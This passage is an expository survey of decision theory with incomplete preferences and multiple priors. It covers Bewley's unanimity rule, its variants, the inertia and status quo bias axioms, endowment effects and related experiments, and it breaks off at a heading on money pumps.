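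The justifiable rule has exactly the same strict preferences as Bewley's, since the agent always chooses f over g only if f does better under every prior. Lehrer and Teper's rule treats options that Bewley calls incomparable as indifferent, though adding a small bonus to one of them need not make the agent strictly prefer it. The two rules still predict different choices, since a justifiable agent holding the ticket might or might not accept 40 for it, while Bewley's agent always keeps it.

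### Giving priors different weights

Under Bewley's rule, any prior in the set can veto a change, however small the loss it predicts. Faro gives the example of a central banker whose advisers mostly expect a large gain from a policy, while a few expect a tiny loss. Faro's variational version lets the banker overrule those few:

f ≽ g if and only if EU_p(f) + c(p) ≥ EU_p(g) for every prior p.

Here c(p) is the largest expected loss the agent will accept under p. It is zero for the priors the agent trusts most and infinite for those it ignores. If c takes only these two values, the rule is Bewley's.

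Suppose the agent accepts no loss under priors from 0.4 to 0.6. Below 0.4 the acceptable loss rises steadily, reaching 10 at 0.3, and the agent ignores all other priors. It will buy a ticket for 38, because the expected loss under the prior 0.3 is only 8. It will then buy another at the same price for the same reason. But it cannot rank buying two tickets against buying none, because the expected loss under 0.3 is then 16. Transitivity fails because losses that are acceptable one at a time can add up to an unacceptable loss.

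Faro also constructs a cycle of strict preferences among four bets on a horse race with one famous horse and four unknown ones. Every bet pays 100 if the famous horse wins. If an unknown horse wins, a bet pays 70, 80, 90 or 100 depending on which one it is, and these amounts rotate from one bet to the next. Switching to the next bet loses 10 if any of three unknown horses wins and gains 30 if the fourth does. An agent that tolerates a loss of 10 on the unknown horses strictly prefers each switch, and after four switches it holds the first bet again.

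Adding either transitivity or independence to Faro's axioms gives Bewley's rule, and adding completeness gives a single prior. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses the variational rule for members of a group because that rule allows degrees of ambiguity.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, instead lets the set of priors depend on what is at stake:

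f ≽ g if and only if EU_p(f) ≥ EU_p(g) for every prior p in D(f, g),

where the set D(f, g) grows with the stakes of the choice. Hill imagines an urn of unknown composition from which someone has drawn fifteen balls, replacing each one, and seen nine black. One bet wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white. Another wins $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white. Both break even if the probability of black is 0.4. The draws are enough to reject 0.4 at the 10% significance level, which may be good enough for the small bet, but a person could reasonably want stronger evidence before taking the large one.

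Independence rules this pattern out, because the small bet is equivalent to a 1-in-100,000 chance of the large one. Hill weakens independence and transitivity so that they no longer force the agent to have a preference at high stakes. Any preference it does have must still be the one the usual axioms require. Hill's agent can therefore lack a preference that transitivity would require, but its preferences are never cyclical, unlike those of Faro's agent. If it has to choose without a preference, one option is to use only the beliefs it holds with enough confidence for the stakes, like a government that bases climate policy on established science alone. It can also use all its beliefs, however tentative, like an entrepreneur who follows a hunch.

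### Comparing best and worst cases

The twofold preferences of Echenique and colleagues, which rank an act higher only if its worst case beats the other's best case, can use different priors for the two acts:

f ≻ g if and only if min over p in C of EU_p(f) > max over p in D of EU_p(g).

A larger C makes the agent more reluctant to adopt an ambiguous alternative, and a larger D makes it more reluctant to give up an ambiguous status quo. A doctor might want a large C in order to hold a new treatment to a higher standard than the existing one.

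Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, compare worst cases with worst cases and best cases with best cases. Their agent has a pessimistic self and an optimistic self, and prefers f to g only if both agree:

f ≻ g if and only if min over p in C of EU_p(f) > min over p in C of EU_p(g), and max over p in D of EU_p(f) > max over p in D of EU_p(g).

If all the rules use the same set of priors, every twofold preference is also a Bewley preference, and every Bewley preference is also a dual-self preference. The three rules agree whenever one of the options has a certain payoff. The table applies these rules, maxmin and the justifiable rule to three choices, using the set of priors from 0.3 to 0.6.

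| Rule | Ticket on H, or 40 | Ticket on H, or ticket on not-H | Ticket on H, or the same ticket plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley | no ranking | no ranking | ticket plus 1 |
| Maxmin | 40 | ticket on not-H | ticket plus 1 |
| Justifiable | either | either | ticket plus 1 |
| Twofold | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking |
| Dual selves | no ranking | ticket on not-H | ticket plus 1 |

The dual-self rule and Bewley's differ on the middle choice. The ticket on not-H is worth 40 to 70 and the ticket on H is worth 30 to 60, so both selves prefer the ticket on not-H. Yet under the prior 0.6, the ticket on H is worth 20 more. The dual-self agent ignores this because it never compares the two tickets under the same prior. Bardier and colleagues also show when a forced choice based on these preferences is equivalent to ranking acts by a weighted average of their worst and best cases.

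### Several sets of priors

The generalized Bewley preferences in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* include both unanimity and the justifiable rule. Suppose the agent consults several panels of experts, each with its own set of priors P, and weakly prefers f to g if at least one panel is unanimous:

f ≽ g if and only if max over panels P of min over p in P of [EU_p(f) − EU_p(g)] ≥ 0.

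With a single panel, this is the weak unanimity rule. If every panel has only one member, it is the justifiable rule.

Panels with no prior in common can produce absurd results. If one panel's priors run from 0.3 to 0.4 and another's from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent weakly prefers a sure 40 to the ticket and the ticket to a sure 50. The axiom of constant-bound transitivity excludes such cases by requiring that x ≽ y whenever x and y are constant acts with x ≽ f and f ≽ y. It holds exactly when every two panels share at least one prior. With panels from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent weakly prefers the ticket to sure amounts up to 40, weakly prefers sure amounts of 50 or more to the ticket, and cannot rank the ticket against amounts in between.

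Constant-bound transitivity and completeness have opposite effects. Consider two conditions, (1) that some panel unanimously supports f over g and (2) that every panel has at least one member who supports f over g. For a suitable collection of panels, a generalized Bewley agent with complete preferences behaves as if either condition were enough for it to weakly prefer f, while one that satisfies constant-bound transitivity behaves as if it needed both. An agent that satisfies both axioms averages the margins by which f passes or fails the two conditions, and weakly prefers f if the average is not negative. With only two states, as in the running example, such an agent always has a single prior.

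## Keeping the status quo when options cannot be compared

When someone offers to swap the ticket on H for 40, the unanimity rule does not rank the two options, but the agent still ends up with one of them. Bewley added a separate assumption about behavior to determine which one.

### The inertia assumption

Bewley assumed that the agent has a status quo and accepts an alternative only if it prefers the alternative to the status quo. Let s be the status quo and A the set of available options, including s. If A contains no f with f ≻ s, the agent keeps s. Otherwise, the agent can move to an undominated option that it prefers to s. When A is finite, such an option exists because the agent can start with any option it prefers to s and keep moving to a preferred one until it prefers no option in A to the current one. By transitivity, it also prefers this last option to s.

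The axioms behind the unanimity rule do not imply inertia. An agent could satisfy all of them and swap incomparable options on a whim. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses a more permissive rule, known as maximality, which allows the agent to choose any undominated option:

C(A) = {f in A : there is no g in A with g ≻ f}.

Under this rule, an agent that owns the ticket and is offered 40 for it may keep the ticket or sell it. Mogensen finds the rule attractive mainly because it does not invent a preference where the agent has none. Inertia does not add a preference either, but it rules out the sale.

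Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study a requirement that is weaker in another way. The chosen option must be at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo, but a better option may be available. For example, an agent without a ticket who can buy one for 20 or 25 may pay 25, because that is better than having no ticket. Maximality forbids this because paying 20 is better.

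Mogensen concedes that maximality can permit an option that is not the best under any prior. Suppose the agent can have 45 in cash, the ticket on H or the ticket on not-H. It cannot rank the cash against either ticket, so maximality permits the cash. Yet under every prior from 0.3 to 0.6, one of the tickets is worth at least 50. Inertia has the same defect, since an agent whose status quo is the 45 will keep it. But an agent can prefer a mixture of two options to the status quo even if it prefers neither option on its own, as *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* points out. An equal mixture of the tickets is worth 50 under every prior, so the agent will give up its 45 for a coin toss between them.

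### Buying and selling prices

Inertia produces a gap between buying and selling prices. The agent in the running example buys the ticket only below 30 and, once it owns the ticket, sells it only above 60, although its priors and utility function stay the same.

Economists call a gap of this kind the endowment effect. Dorst's *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Incomparability?* describes the classic experiment with coffee mugs, in which the median buyer would pay $2.25 and the median seller wanted about $5. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The agent in the running example is not loss averse, because its utility is linear in money. The gap of 30 comes entirely from the range of priors and would disappear if the agent had only one prior.

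*Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) turns these prices into a test of completeness. Let t(f, g) be the most an agent holding g could pay for f and still be at least as well off by its own judgment. If t(f, g) is negative, the agent needs compensation to make the swap. For Bewley's preferences, f and g are incomparable exactly when the agent needs compensation in both directions. In the running example, it needs an extra 10 to swap 40 in cash for the ticket and an extra 20 to swap the ticket for 40. Preferences are complete only if t(f, g) + t(g, f) = 0 for every pair. *Incomplete preferences, willingness to pay, and willingness to accept* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2022) also uses prices to detect incompleteness. An experimenter has to ask for the agent's price both when it holds the cash and when it holds the ticket, because an agent that keeps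 40 behaves the same way whether it prefers the cash or cannot rank the two.

A loss-averse person would also ask for compensation in both directions, so the test works only if preferences do not change with ownership. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, defends that assumption. He argues that if we treat a person with a mug and the same person without one as two agents with different preferences, we can no longer judge whether a trade makes the person better or worse off. Incomplete preferences explain the reluctance to trade without requiring preferences to change.

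Someone with complete preferences and no loss aversion can also demand more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it. In *Caution and Reference Effects*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) describe a person who is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 and values every change by its worst case. When buying, the worst case is that the mug is worth only $1, so the person will pay at most $1. When selling, the worst case is that it is worth $2, so they will accept no less than $2.

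Bewley's theory also predicts no gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay for a lottery with known chances, since the agent can rank all constant acts. Chapman, Dean and colleagues surveyed 4,000 American adults for *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*. They found a gap for lotteries, and it had little to do with loss aversion. Indecision about tastes could produce such a gap.

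### Choosing among several improvements

Inertia tells the agent when to leave the status quo but not where to go if several options beat it. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* mentions rules for this case that range from weighing the effect on future decisions to simply picking a midpoint. Another possibility is to choose the option with the largest worst-case gain over the status quo:

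G(f; s) = min over p in C of [EU_p(f) − EU_p(s)].

This is the price t(f, s) when utility is linear in money. G(f; s) is positive exactly when f ≻ s, and it is zero when f is the status quo. An agent that maximizes G and keeps the status quo if there is a tie therefore satisfies the inertia assumption. It also never picks a dominated option. If f ≻ g, then f gains more than g under every prior, including the one at which f's gain is smallest, so G(f; s) > G(g; s).

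Suppose an agent with no ticket can either buy one for 20 or accept a gift of 15. Both options beat the status quo, but the agent cannot rank them because its expected gain from buying ranges from 10 to 40 across its priors. It takes the gift because buying has a worst-case expected gain of only 10. An agent that used only the midpoint of the priors, 0.45, would expect to gain 25 from the ticket and would buy it.

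Maximizing G gives the same choices as maxmin when the status quo is a sure amount, but the two can differ when it is ambiguous. Suppose the agent owns the ticket and can either receive a bonus of 5 on top of it or sell it for 62. Taking the bonus gains 5 under every prior, while selling gains only 2 under the prior 0.6, so an agent who maximizes G takes the bonus. An agent who uses maxmin would sell, because the ticket plus 5 could be worth as little as 35. Maximizing G therefore favors options that resemble the status quo even after the agent has decided to leave it. The unanimity rule and the inertia assumption do not require this extra caution.

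### Bewley's two senses of rationality

Economists often call behavior rational if it maximizes some preference. An agent that keeps the ticket when offered 40, and keeps 40 when offered the ticket, seems to fail this standard because no fixed strict preference explains both choices. According to a review of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), Bewley's central problem in the paper was to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality.

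Bewley's defence distinguishes two meanings of "rational". In the first, people use reason and the available information to further their own interests and values, so their behavior serves whatever preferences they have. In the second, a preference must lie behind everything they do. Bewley accepted the first requirement but thought the second was probably false unless preference is defined as whatever a person chooses, which would mean that someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is doing what they want.

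Bewley's agent is rational in the first sense. It never turns down an alternative that is better under every prior or accepts one that is worse under every prior. Its preferences explain only some of its choices. Bewley added that the unexplained choices could even be erratic or intransitive without making a person irrational, because the person is not pursuing any goal through them.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that incomplete preferences are irrational in themselves. It gives less support to the inertia assumption, because an agent that picks freely among undominated options also serves every preference it has. The agent is therefore allowed to keep the status quo but not required to. Where the priors disagree, predictions still depend on the inertia assumption, and they vary with what the status quo is.

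### What counts as the status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, define the status quo as doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision. These are often the same, but not always. Suppose the ticket's issuer will buy it back tomorrow for 40 unless the agent objects. If the status quo is what the agent now owns, the agent objects and keeps the ticket. If the status quo is what happens when the agent does nothing, it allows the sale, even though it would have refused to sell at that price the day before. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* asks whether people would still favor what they own if an experimenter announced a trade that would go ahead unless they objected.

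The second definition has the advantage that it still works when the world changes. John, the smoker with five different estimates of his heart risk, will have changing arteries even if he refuses a new drug. His status quo is therefore the act of going without the drug, with whatever outcome that brings in each state. Under inertia, he falls back on this act because the priors disagree, not because it is assumed to be safe.

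Once an agent adopts a plan, the plan itself has to become the status quo. Suppose the agent that gave up 45 for a coin toss between the two tickets gets the ticket on H. If the 45 were still the status quo, the agent would back out, because it cannot rank that ticket against 45. It would back out after the other result too, so it could never carry out a plan that it strictly preferred. *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* shows that an agent can sometimes achieve an undominated plan through a limited calculation in each period, ignoring distant states. However, if a state that the agent ignored then arises, the plan may not supply a status quo.

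Treating plans this way also makes it easier to defend people who continue a project because they have already invested in it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, includes this sunk cost effect in a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences. Inertia is a defense only when the person cannot rank continuing against stopping. If stopping is better under every prior, the money already spent does not justify continuing.

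Sometimes the status quo is no longer available, as when a landlord sells a tenant's home. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva object that models like Bewley's specify behavior only when the status quo is available or when there is no status quo, while theirs applies whether or not the reference point is still an option. The tenant could still compare each new home with the old one by its worst-case gain, but that requires more than the inertia assumption.

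People may also measure changes from what they expected rather than from what they have. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) found results consistent with this in experiments on work and exchange. Someone who came to a market expecting to sell might then treat selling as the status quo. In *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, Chambers and Melkonyan (2020) develop a way to determine the status quo within the model instead of assuming it. Without such a method, an economist can explain almost any choice between incomparable options by picking a status quo that fits it afterwards.

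### Changing the description

Suppose a host tells one guest, "This ticket is yours, but you can return it for 40", and another, "This 40 is yours, but you can spend it on a ticket". Both guests have priors from 0.3 to 0.6 and choose between the same two options, but the first keeps the ticket and the second keeps the cash. It seems odd that a rational choice should depend on wording that changes no outcome in any state.

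One reply is that neither guest has chosen badly, since neither can say that the other's choice is better. The wording also matters only for some amounts. Both guests would end up with the ticket if the amount were 20 and with the cash if it were 70. But between 30 and 60 the host effectively decides for them, which is a concern if the host has something to gain. This happens more often when the guests' range of priors is wider.

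The choice of default can also be evidence that the default is a good option. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) consider an employee who knows little about pensions and assumes that a benevolent administration has made the most common contribution the default. The employee might do well to accept it, although a whole workforce that reasons this way can end up copying a poor choice. In *Rational status quo*, Wang and Gilboa (2019) describe a decision maker who keeps the current choice as long as the theory that it is best beats every rival theory. These arguments justify following some defaults by changing the agent's beliefs. Bewley's agent, however, would keep a ticket it had received by a coin toss, even though that default carries no information.

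### Reasons to favor the status quo

*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* presents inertia as a form of caution, in which people don't change their position if they are unsure that the change will leave them better off. But staying can be just as much of a gamble, so caution alone doesn't favor the ticket just because the agent already has it. For example, an owner who turns down 50 for the ticket has an expected loss of 20 under the prior 0.3.

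A better argument looks beyond a single choice. Dorst points out that free trading between incomparable options can take a person, step by step, to something worse than what they started with. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless a change is unambiguously better. Yet an agent could get the same protection by using the prior 0.45 whenever its priors disagree. It would then have a complete ranking, and could not trade its way down to something it considered worse. Bewley's agent avoids relying on a number it cannot justify, but it relies on a starting point that may be equally arbitrary. The argument therefore supports having some consistent way of settling hard cases, and inertia is only one of them. (Other economists have derived a bias toward the status quo from axioms about choice itself.)

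Inertia may still describe people's behavior well. Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that behavior needs a motive and that preferences are often fuzzy, so people stay where they are when they have no clear motive to move. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a substantial bias toward the status quo in the health and retirement plans that university faculty chose. Mandler (2004) predicts that such behavior can persist because it is consistent with self-interest, whereas one might expect people to unlearn a mistake. Maltz and Romagnoli's results in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (2015) fit Bewley's theory less well. They found the bias when only one of the two options was ambiguous, but not when both were.

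## Axioms for choice that depends on the status quo

Bewley starts with an agent that cannot rank some options and assumes that it keeps the status quo. Other economists start from observable choices, including a tendency to keep the status quo, and ask what kind of preferences could produce them.

### Improvement on every criterion

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, describe an agent by its choices in two kinds of problem. In the first, the agent already has an option x in a set S when it chooses from S, and c(S, x) is the set of options it is willing to choose. In the second, it chooses from S without having any of the options, and c(S) is the set of options it is willing to choose.

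The status quo bias axiom is that if y is in c(S, x), then c(S, y) contains only y. An agent that would leave x for y would therefore insist on y if it already had y. The remaining axioms are simplest in the form that Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, later gave them:

- For a fixed status quo, or with none, removing options that the agent would not have chosen does not change its choice.
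- If the agent would leave x for y when it has only these two options, it chooses only y when it has neither.
- *Status quo irrelevance*: a status quo that the agent would give up for any other available option has no effect on which one it picks.

Given these axioms, the moves that an agent is willing to make must be transitive. Suppose it would leave z for x, and x for y, but not z for y. If it starts with z and all three options are available, it chooses x. The status quo bias axiom then requires it to choose only x when it starts with x, which contradicts the assumption that it would leave x for y.

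A transitive but incomplete ranking of this kind is equivalent to agreement among several complete rankings. If there are finitely many options, the axioms hold exactly when there are criteria u₁, …, u_k such that the agent always maximizes the sum u₁ + … + u_k, but with a status quo x chooses only among the options that score at least as high as x on every criterion. With only one criterion, the agent is an ordinary utility maximizer that is never indifferent.

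For example, suppose a worker scores jobs on pay and free time. Her present job scores 5 on both. One offer scores 9 on pay and 4 on free time, and another scores 6 on both. If she were unemployed and had to take one of the three jobs, she would take the first offer, which has the highest total. Since she already has a job, she rejects that offer because it scores lower than her present job on free time, and she takes the second. The status quo therefore affects her choice even though she does not keep it.

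If the options are acts and each criterion is expected utility under one prior, this test becomes the unanimity rule. But the criteria in the theorem could equally represent tastes instead of beliefs. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that people can hold several views about a trade-off when the goods don't all provide the same kind of benefit.

The 2013 model weakens the status quo bias axiom so that it covers only choices between two options. If the agent would leave x for y, it must be willing to choose y when it has neither, and if so, it must also be willing to keep y when it already has it. The proof of transitivity no longer works because it used a choice among three options. A utility function U replaces the list of criteria, and each status quo x has a set Q(x) of options the agent is willing to consider. The agent maximizes U over the available options in Q(x).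 If Q(x) contains everything, the status quo makes no difference, and if it contains only x, the agent always keeps x.

This agent may move from z to x and from x to y, but refuse to move directly from z to y. A series of strict improvements still cannot lead it back to where it started, because U rises at each step. Masatlioglu and Ok also show that status quo bias need not produce a gap between buying and selling prices, although economists often treat the two as the same.

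### Ortoleva's preferences for each status quo

*Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008; journal version 2010) applies this approach to acts. The agent has a complete preference ≽_f for each possible status quo f, and a preference ≽₀ for choices without one. If the agent keeps f when it could have had g or h, no choice shows how it ranks g against h. Ortoleva assumes that it ranks them as it would without a status quo.

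The axioms are these:

- *Weak monotonicity*: the agent gives up g for f if f is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Acts that are equally good in every state are interchangeable.
- *Continuity*: ≽₀ is continuous, and small changes in the acts do not abruptly reverse a willingness to leave the status quo, except where one act is at least as good in every state.
- *Independence with a status quo*: g ≽_f f if and only if λg + (1−λ)h is weakly preferred to λf + (1−λ)h when the latter is the status quo, for every act h and every λ above 0 and up to 1.
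- *Status quo irrelevance*: if g ≽_f f and h ≽_f f, then g ≽_f h if and only if g ≽₀ h.
- *Status quo bias*: if g ≽_f f or g ≽₀ f, then g ≻_g f.

Independence here applies only to the decision to keep or leave the status quo. An agent that would swap 40 for some bet would also swap a coin toss between 40 and a third option h for a coin toss between the bet and h. The axiom does not restrict how the agent compares two alternatives with each other, so it allows ambiguity aversion. To illustrate status quo irrelevance, Ortoleva imagines someone whose default dinner is pet food. The default is so bad that it should not affect the choice between a French and an Italian restaurant.

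The theorem is that these axioms hold exactly when the agent has a utility function u, a set of priors C and a function V, and chooses as follows. When h is the status quo, an act f passes if its expected utility is at least as high as h's under every prior in C and higher under at least one. The agent moves only to an act that passes. If several pass, it chooses the one with the highest V, which is an increasing function of an act's expected utilities under all the priors. Without a status quo, it uses V to rank all acts.

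The proof defines a relation in which f beats g if the agent would give up g for f. This relation is transitive, for much the same reason as in Masatlioglu and Ok's model, and Ortoleva's axioms ensure that it satisfies independence and continuity. By weak monotonicity, the agent always gives up a worse lottery for a better one, so the relation is complete for constant acts. Bewley's theorem then gives u and C. Weak monotonicity also implies that the agent has no status quo bias between lotteries with known chances, unless it is indifferent between them.

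Ortoleva's axioms exclude some agents that Bewley's theory allows. Consider an agent whose priors all give red a probability of one third in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn. It would swap a bet on red for a lottery with a slightly higher known chance of the same prize, and would swap a lottery with a slightly lower chance for the bet. By continuity, it would swap in both directions when the chance is exactly one third, which the status quo bias axiom forbids. Ortoleva's agent therefore cannot be certain that red has a probability of one third. It also cannot have a single prior. In return, the axioms guarantee a gap between buying and selling prices, unlike those of Masatlioglu and Ok.

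Ortoleva presents the theorem as a behavioral justification for Bewley's incomplete preferences. But the incomplete relation describes only which swaps the agent would make. The agent also has the complete ranking ≽₀, so if it picks the ticket over 40 when it owns neither, it can evidently compare them. The axioms do not explain why owning the 40 should stop it from acting on that comparison.

### One prior inside the set

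If ≽₀ also satisfies ordinary independence, V(f) is EU_ρ(f) for a single prior ρ in the interior of C. In the running example, C is the range from 0.3 to 0.6 and ρ could be 0.45. Without a status quo, this agent values the ticket at 45 and chooses it over 40. If the agent already has 40, it keeps the 40, because the ticket is worth only 30 under the prior 0.3.

The prior ρ cannot be an endpoint. If it were 0.3, an agent without a status quo would be indifferent between the ticket and 30, so the status quo bias axiom would require an agent whose status quo is 30 to keep it. Yet the ticket is worth at least 30 under every prior and more under most, so that agent should also be willing to switch.

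Among several improvements, this agent picks the one with the highest expected utility under ρ. It would buy a ticket for 20 rather than accept a gift of 15, unlike an agent that maximizes its worst-case gain. Another version replaces ρ with a smaller set of priors inside C and ranks acts by maxmin over that set. If the set ran from 0.4 to 0.5, the agent would value the ticket at 40 when it had no status quo.

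### A status quo can create ambiguity aversion

Ortoleva shows that having a status quo never makes the agent less willing to hedge. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Without a status quo, the agent then values the tickets on H and not-H at 50 each, and an equal mixture of them at 50 too. If the agent's status quo is 45, neither ticket passes but the mixture does, just as under Bewley's rule. The agent now strictly prefers the mixture to either ticket, although it was indifferent among all three without a status quo.

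A constant status quo also makes the agent more inclined to choose other constant acts. Let ρ be 0.45 again. Suppose the agent can have 40, 42, or the ticket with a bonus of 5. Without a status quo, it takes the ticket and bonus, worth 50. With 40 as the status quo, it takes 42, because the ticket and bonus are worth only 35 under the prior 0.3, less than the status quo. Ortoleva uses this effect to derive a risk premium in a market of risk-neutral investors.

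An ambiguous status quo can have the opposite effect. Consider an agent that owns the ticket and can either add a bonus of 5 to it or exchange it for 52. The agent adds the bonus, because 52 is less than the ticket's value of 60 under the prior 0.6. Without a status quo, it would have taken the 52. Ortoleva cites an Ellsberg-type experiment by Roca and colleagues (2006) in which people tended to keep an ambiguous bet when they could have exchanged it for an unambiguous one.

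### Changing preferences or incomplete ones

Ortoleva's agent has a different preference for each status quo. Mandler had objected in 2004 that this kind of explanation makes many properties of preferences impossible to test. If someone moves from a mug to a pen, from the pen to a candy bar and from the candy bar back to the mug, an economist can say that each move reflects a new preference, so the cycle doesn't violate transitivity. Letting preferences change also makes it harder to predict when people will abandon a decision rule, because one cannot tell whether the rule is hurting them.

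Ortoleva's axioms avoid much of this objection by linking the preferences. For example, a person who would swap f for g but would not make the corresponding swap between mixtures violates independence, even though the status quo differs in the two cases. Welfare is harder to judge because the preferences can conflict. When the owner of 40 turns down the ticket, ≽₀ ranks the ticket above 40, while the preference with 40 as the status quo ranks 40 above the ticket. An economist must decide which ranking represents the person's interests.

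Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, gives axioms for the alternative that Mandler favors. The agent has the same strict preference ≻ whatever it owns, and this preference may be incomplete but has no cycles. If the agent already has an option s, it switches to an undominated option that it prefers to s, or keeps s if there is none. If it has none of the options, it chooses an undominated one that it prefers to at least one other available option, and defers the choice if it doesn't prefer any option to another.

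Let ≻ be Bewley's preference in the running example. An agent who owns neither the ticket nor 40 and is offered a choice between them defers. If 35 is also offered, the agent takes 40, because 40 is better than 35 and the ticket is not better than either amount. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option draws people to the option that dominates it. Gerasimou reports deferral rates of 20% to 45% in studies that allowed people not to choose, though most of those choices were hypothetical.

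Turning down 40 because a ticket is also available may seem perverse. If having neither counted as a status quo worth zero, the agent would prefer either option to it and would take one. Gerasimou leaves "no choice" out of the menu because the agent does not choose it for its merits. This is reasonable when someone puts off choosing between two insurance policies for a day, but less so when the offer is about to expire.

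### Tolerating small losses

Bewley's and Ortoleva's agents reject any change that loses even a little under one prior. Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, axiomatizes an agent that accepts limited losses. Given a default d, it chooses f to

maximize EU_p(f), subject to EU_q(f) ≥ k(q) · EU_q(d) for every prior q.

Here p is the agent's leading prior, utility is zero for the worst outcome, and k(q) is a number between 0 and 1. If k(q) is 0.95, the agent accepts an expected loss of 5% under q, and if k(q) is 0, it ignores q. Except for its treatment of ties, Ortoleva's single-prior version is the special case in which k(q) is 1 for the priors in C and 0 for all others. Savochkin compares the rule to the practice of financial institutions that maximize profit subject to risk limits.

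This agent can violate the status quo bias axiom. Suppose its leading prior is 0.45 and it accepts a loss of up to 15% under any prior from 0.3 to 0.6. It can choose among a sure 40, a small bet that pays 80 if H occurs and 20 otherwise, and a large bet that pays 110 if H occurs and nothing otherwise.

| Option | Value under 0.3 | Value under 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in cash | 40 | 40 |
| Small bet | 38 | 47 |
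| Large bet | 33 | 49.5 |

If the default is 40 in cash, the agent requires at least 34 under the prior 0.3, so it rejects the large bet and takes the small one. If the default is the small bet, it requires only 32.3 and takes the large bet. So the agent chooses the small bet when the default is cash, but gives it up for the large bet when the small bet is itself the default. Savochkin argues that the axiom loses its appeal if the default is just a blame-free point of comparison and does not become more attractive by being the default. The weaker 2013 model of Masatlioglu and Ok allows this pattern.

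### Keeping the status quo because the evidence favors it

Wang and Gilboa derive inertia without incomplete preferences. Their decision maker has a database I, where I(c) is the number of cases of type c. A theory t gives each type of case a probability t(c). The decision maker keeps the status quo as long as the theory t₀, that the status quo is best, fits the database at least as well as every rival theory t:

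∏_c t₀(c)^I(c) ≥ ∏_c t(c)^I(c).

Suppose an employee looks at whether colleagues kept the default pension plan. A colleague keeps it with probability 0.7 under t₀ and 0.4 under the only rival theory. If ten colleagues kept the plan and eight left it, t₀ fits better and the employee stays, but if a ninth leaves, the rival fits better and the employee reconsiders.

Apart from technical assumptions, behavior fits this model exactly when it meets two conditions. First, if each of two databases leads the decision maker to stay, so does their combination. Second, repeating a database any number of times does not change the decision. The second condition is too strict for someone who dismisses one hate crime as an isolated event but would emigrate after many. Wang and Gilboa therefore also allow for a minimum lead that a rival theory must have to prevail. Even then, if some news persuades a person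 to emigrate, more news of exactly the same kind cannot persuade them to stay.

Bewley's agent keeps the status quo unless every prior favors a change, whereas Wang and Gilboa's decision maker abandons t₀ once a single rival theory outperforms it by more than any required lead.

### Data that would separate the models

The most direct test compares a free choice with a choice from a status quo. Suppose a person who owns neither option chooses the ticket over 40, and would not have been willing to take the 40. Gerasimou's axioms imply that the same person would also give up 40 for the ticket. Ortoleva's allow the person to keep the 40. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment by Knetsch (1989) in which about half the participants chose a particular good over another when they had neither, but about 90% kept that good when they already had it. This seems to favor Ortoleva's kind of model, but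 Gerasimou could reply that many participants could not rank the goods and would have deferred if allowed. To settle this, an experiment would have to let participants defer.

If an experimenter visibly assigns the default by tossing a coin, any status quo bias that remains needs an explanation other than Wang and Gilboa's. Experimenters can test for Savochkin's tolerance by offering trades that lose slightly under the worst prior the person considers plausible, but they need independent evidence of which priors those are.

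Status quo irrelevance also implies that when a person would leave the status quo for either of two alternatives, the status quo should not affect which one they pick. Masatlioglu and Ok acknowledge that someone happy to leave a job in New York for either Boston or San Diego might still find that the New York job changes how the two offers compare. They cite experiments by Masatlioglu and Uler in which between 75% and 85% of subjects satisfied the axiom. *Costly switching from a status quo* axiomatizes a model that allows violations, because the cost of switching depends on both the old option and the new one.

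In *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias*, Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2016) found that subjects who left the status quo when there were few alternatives often kept it when there were more. This is harder to reconcile with Bewley's theory and the models of Masatlioglu and Ok, Ortoleva, Savochkin and Gerasimou, in which an agent that can improve on the status quo in a small set can still do so in a larger one. Dean and colleagues suggest that people overlook some options in a large set but always notice the one they have.

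Inattention alone does not explain their other experiment, in which a somewhat risky status quo led some people to choose a much riskier option. Ortoleva's model allows an ambiguous status quo to push people toward another ambiguous act, but the options in this experiment were lotteries, which his agent ranks the same way whatever the status quo is. Masatlioglu and Ok's criteria could produce the effect if people were undecided about how much risk to take.

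## Sequences of choices, money pumps and missed gains

An agent that cannot rank two options can swap one for the other without going against any preference. A few such swaps can leave it with less than it started with. If it refuses them all, it can miss a guaranteed gain.

### A money pump in two swaps

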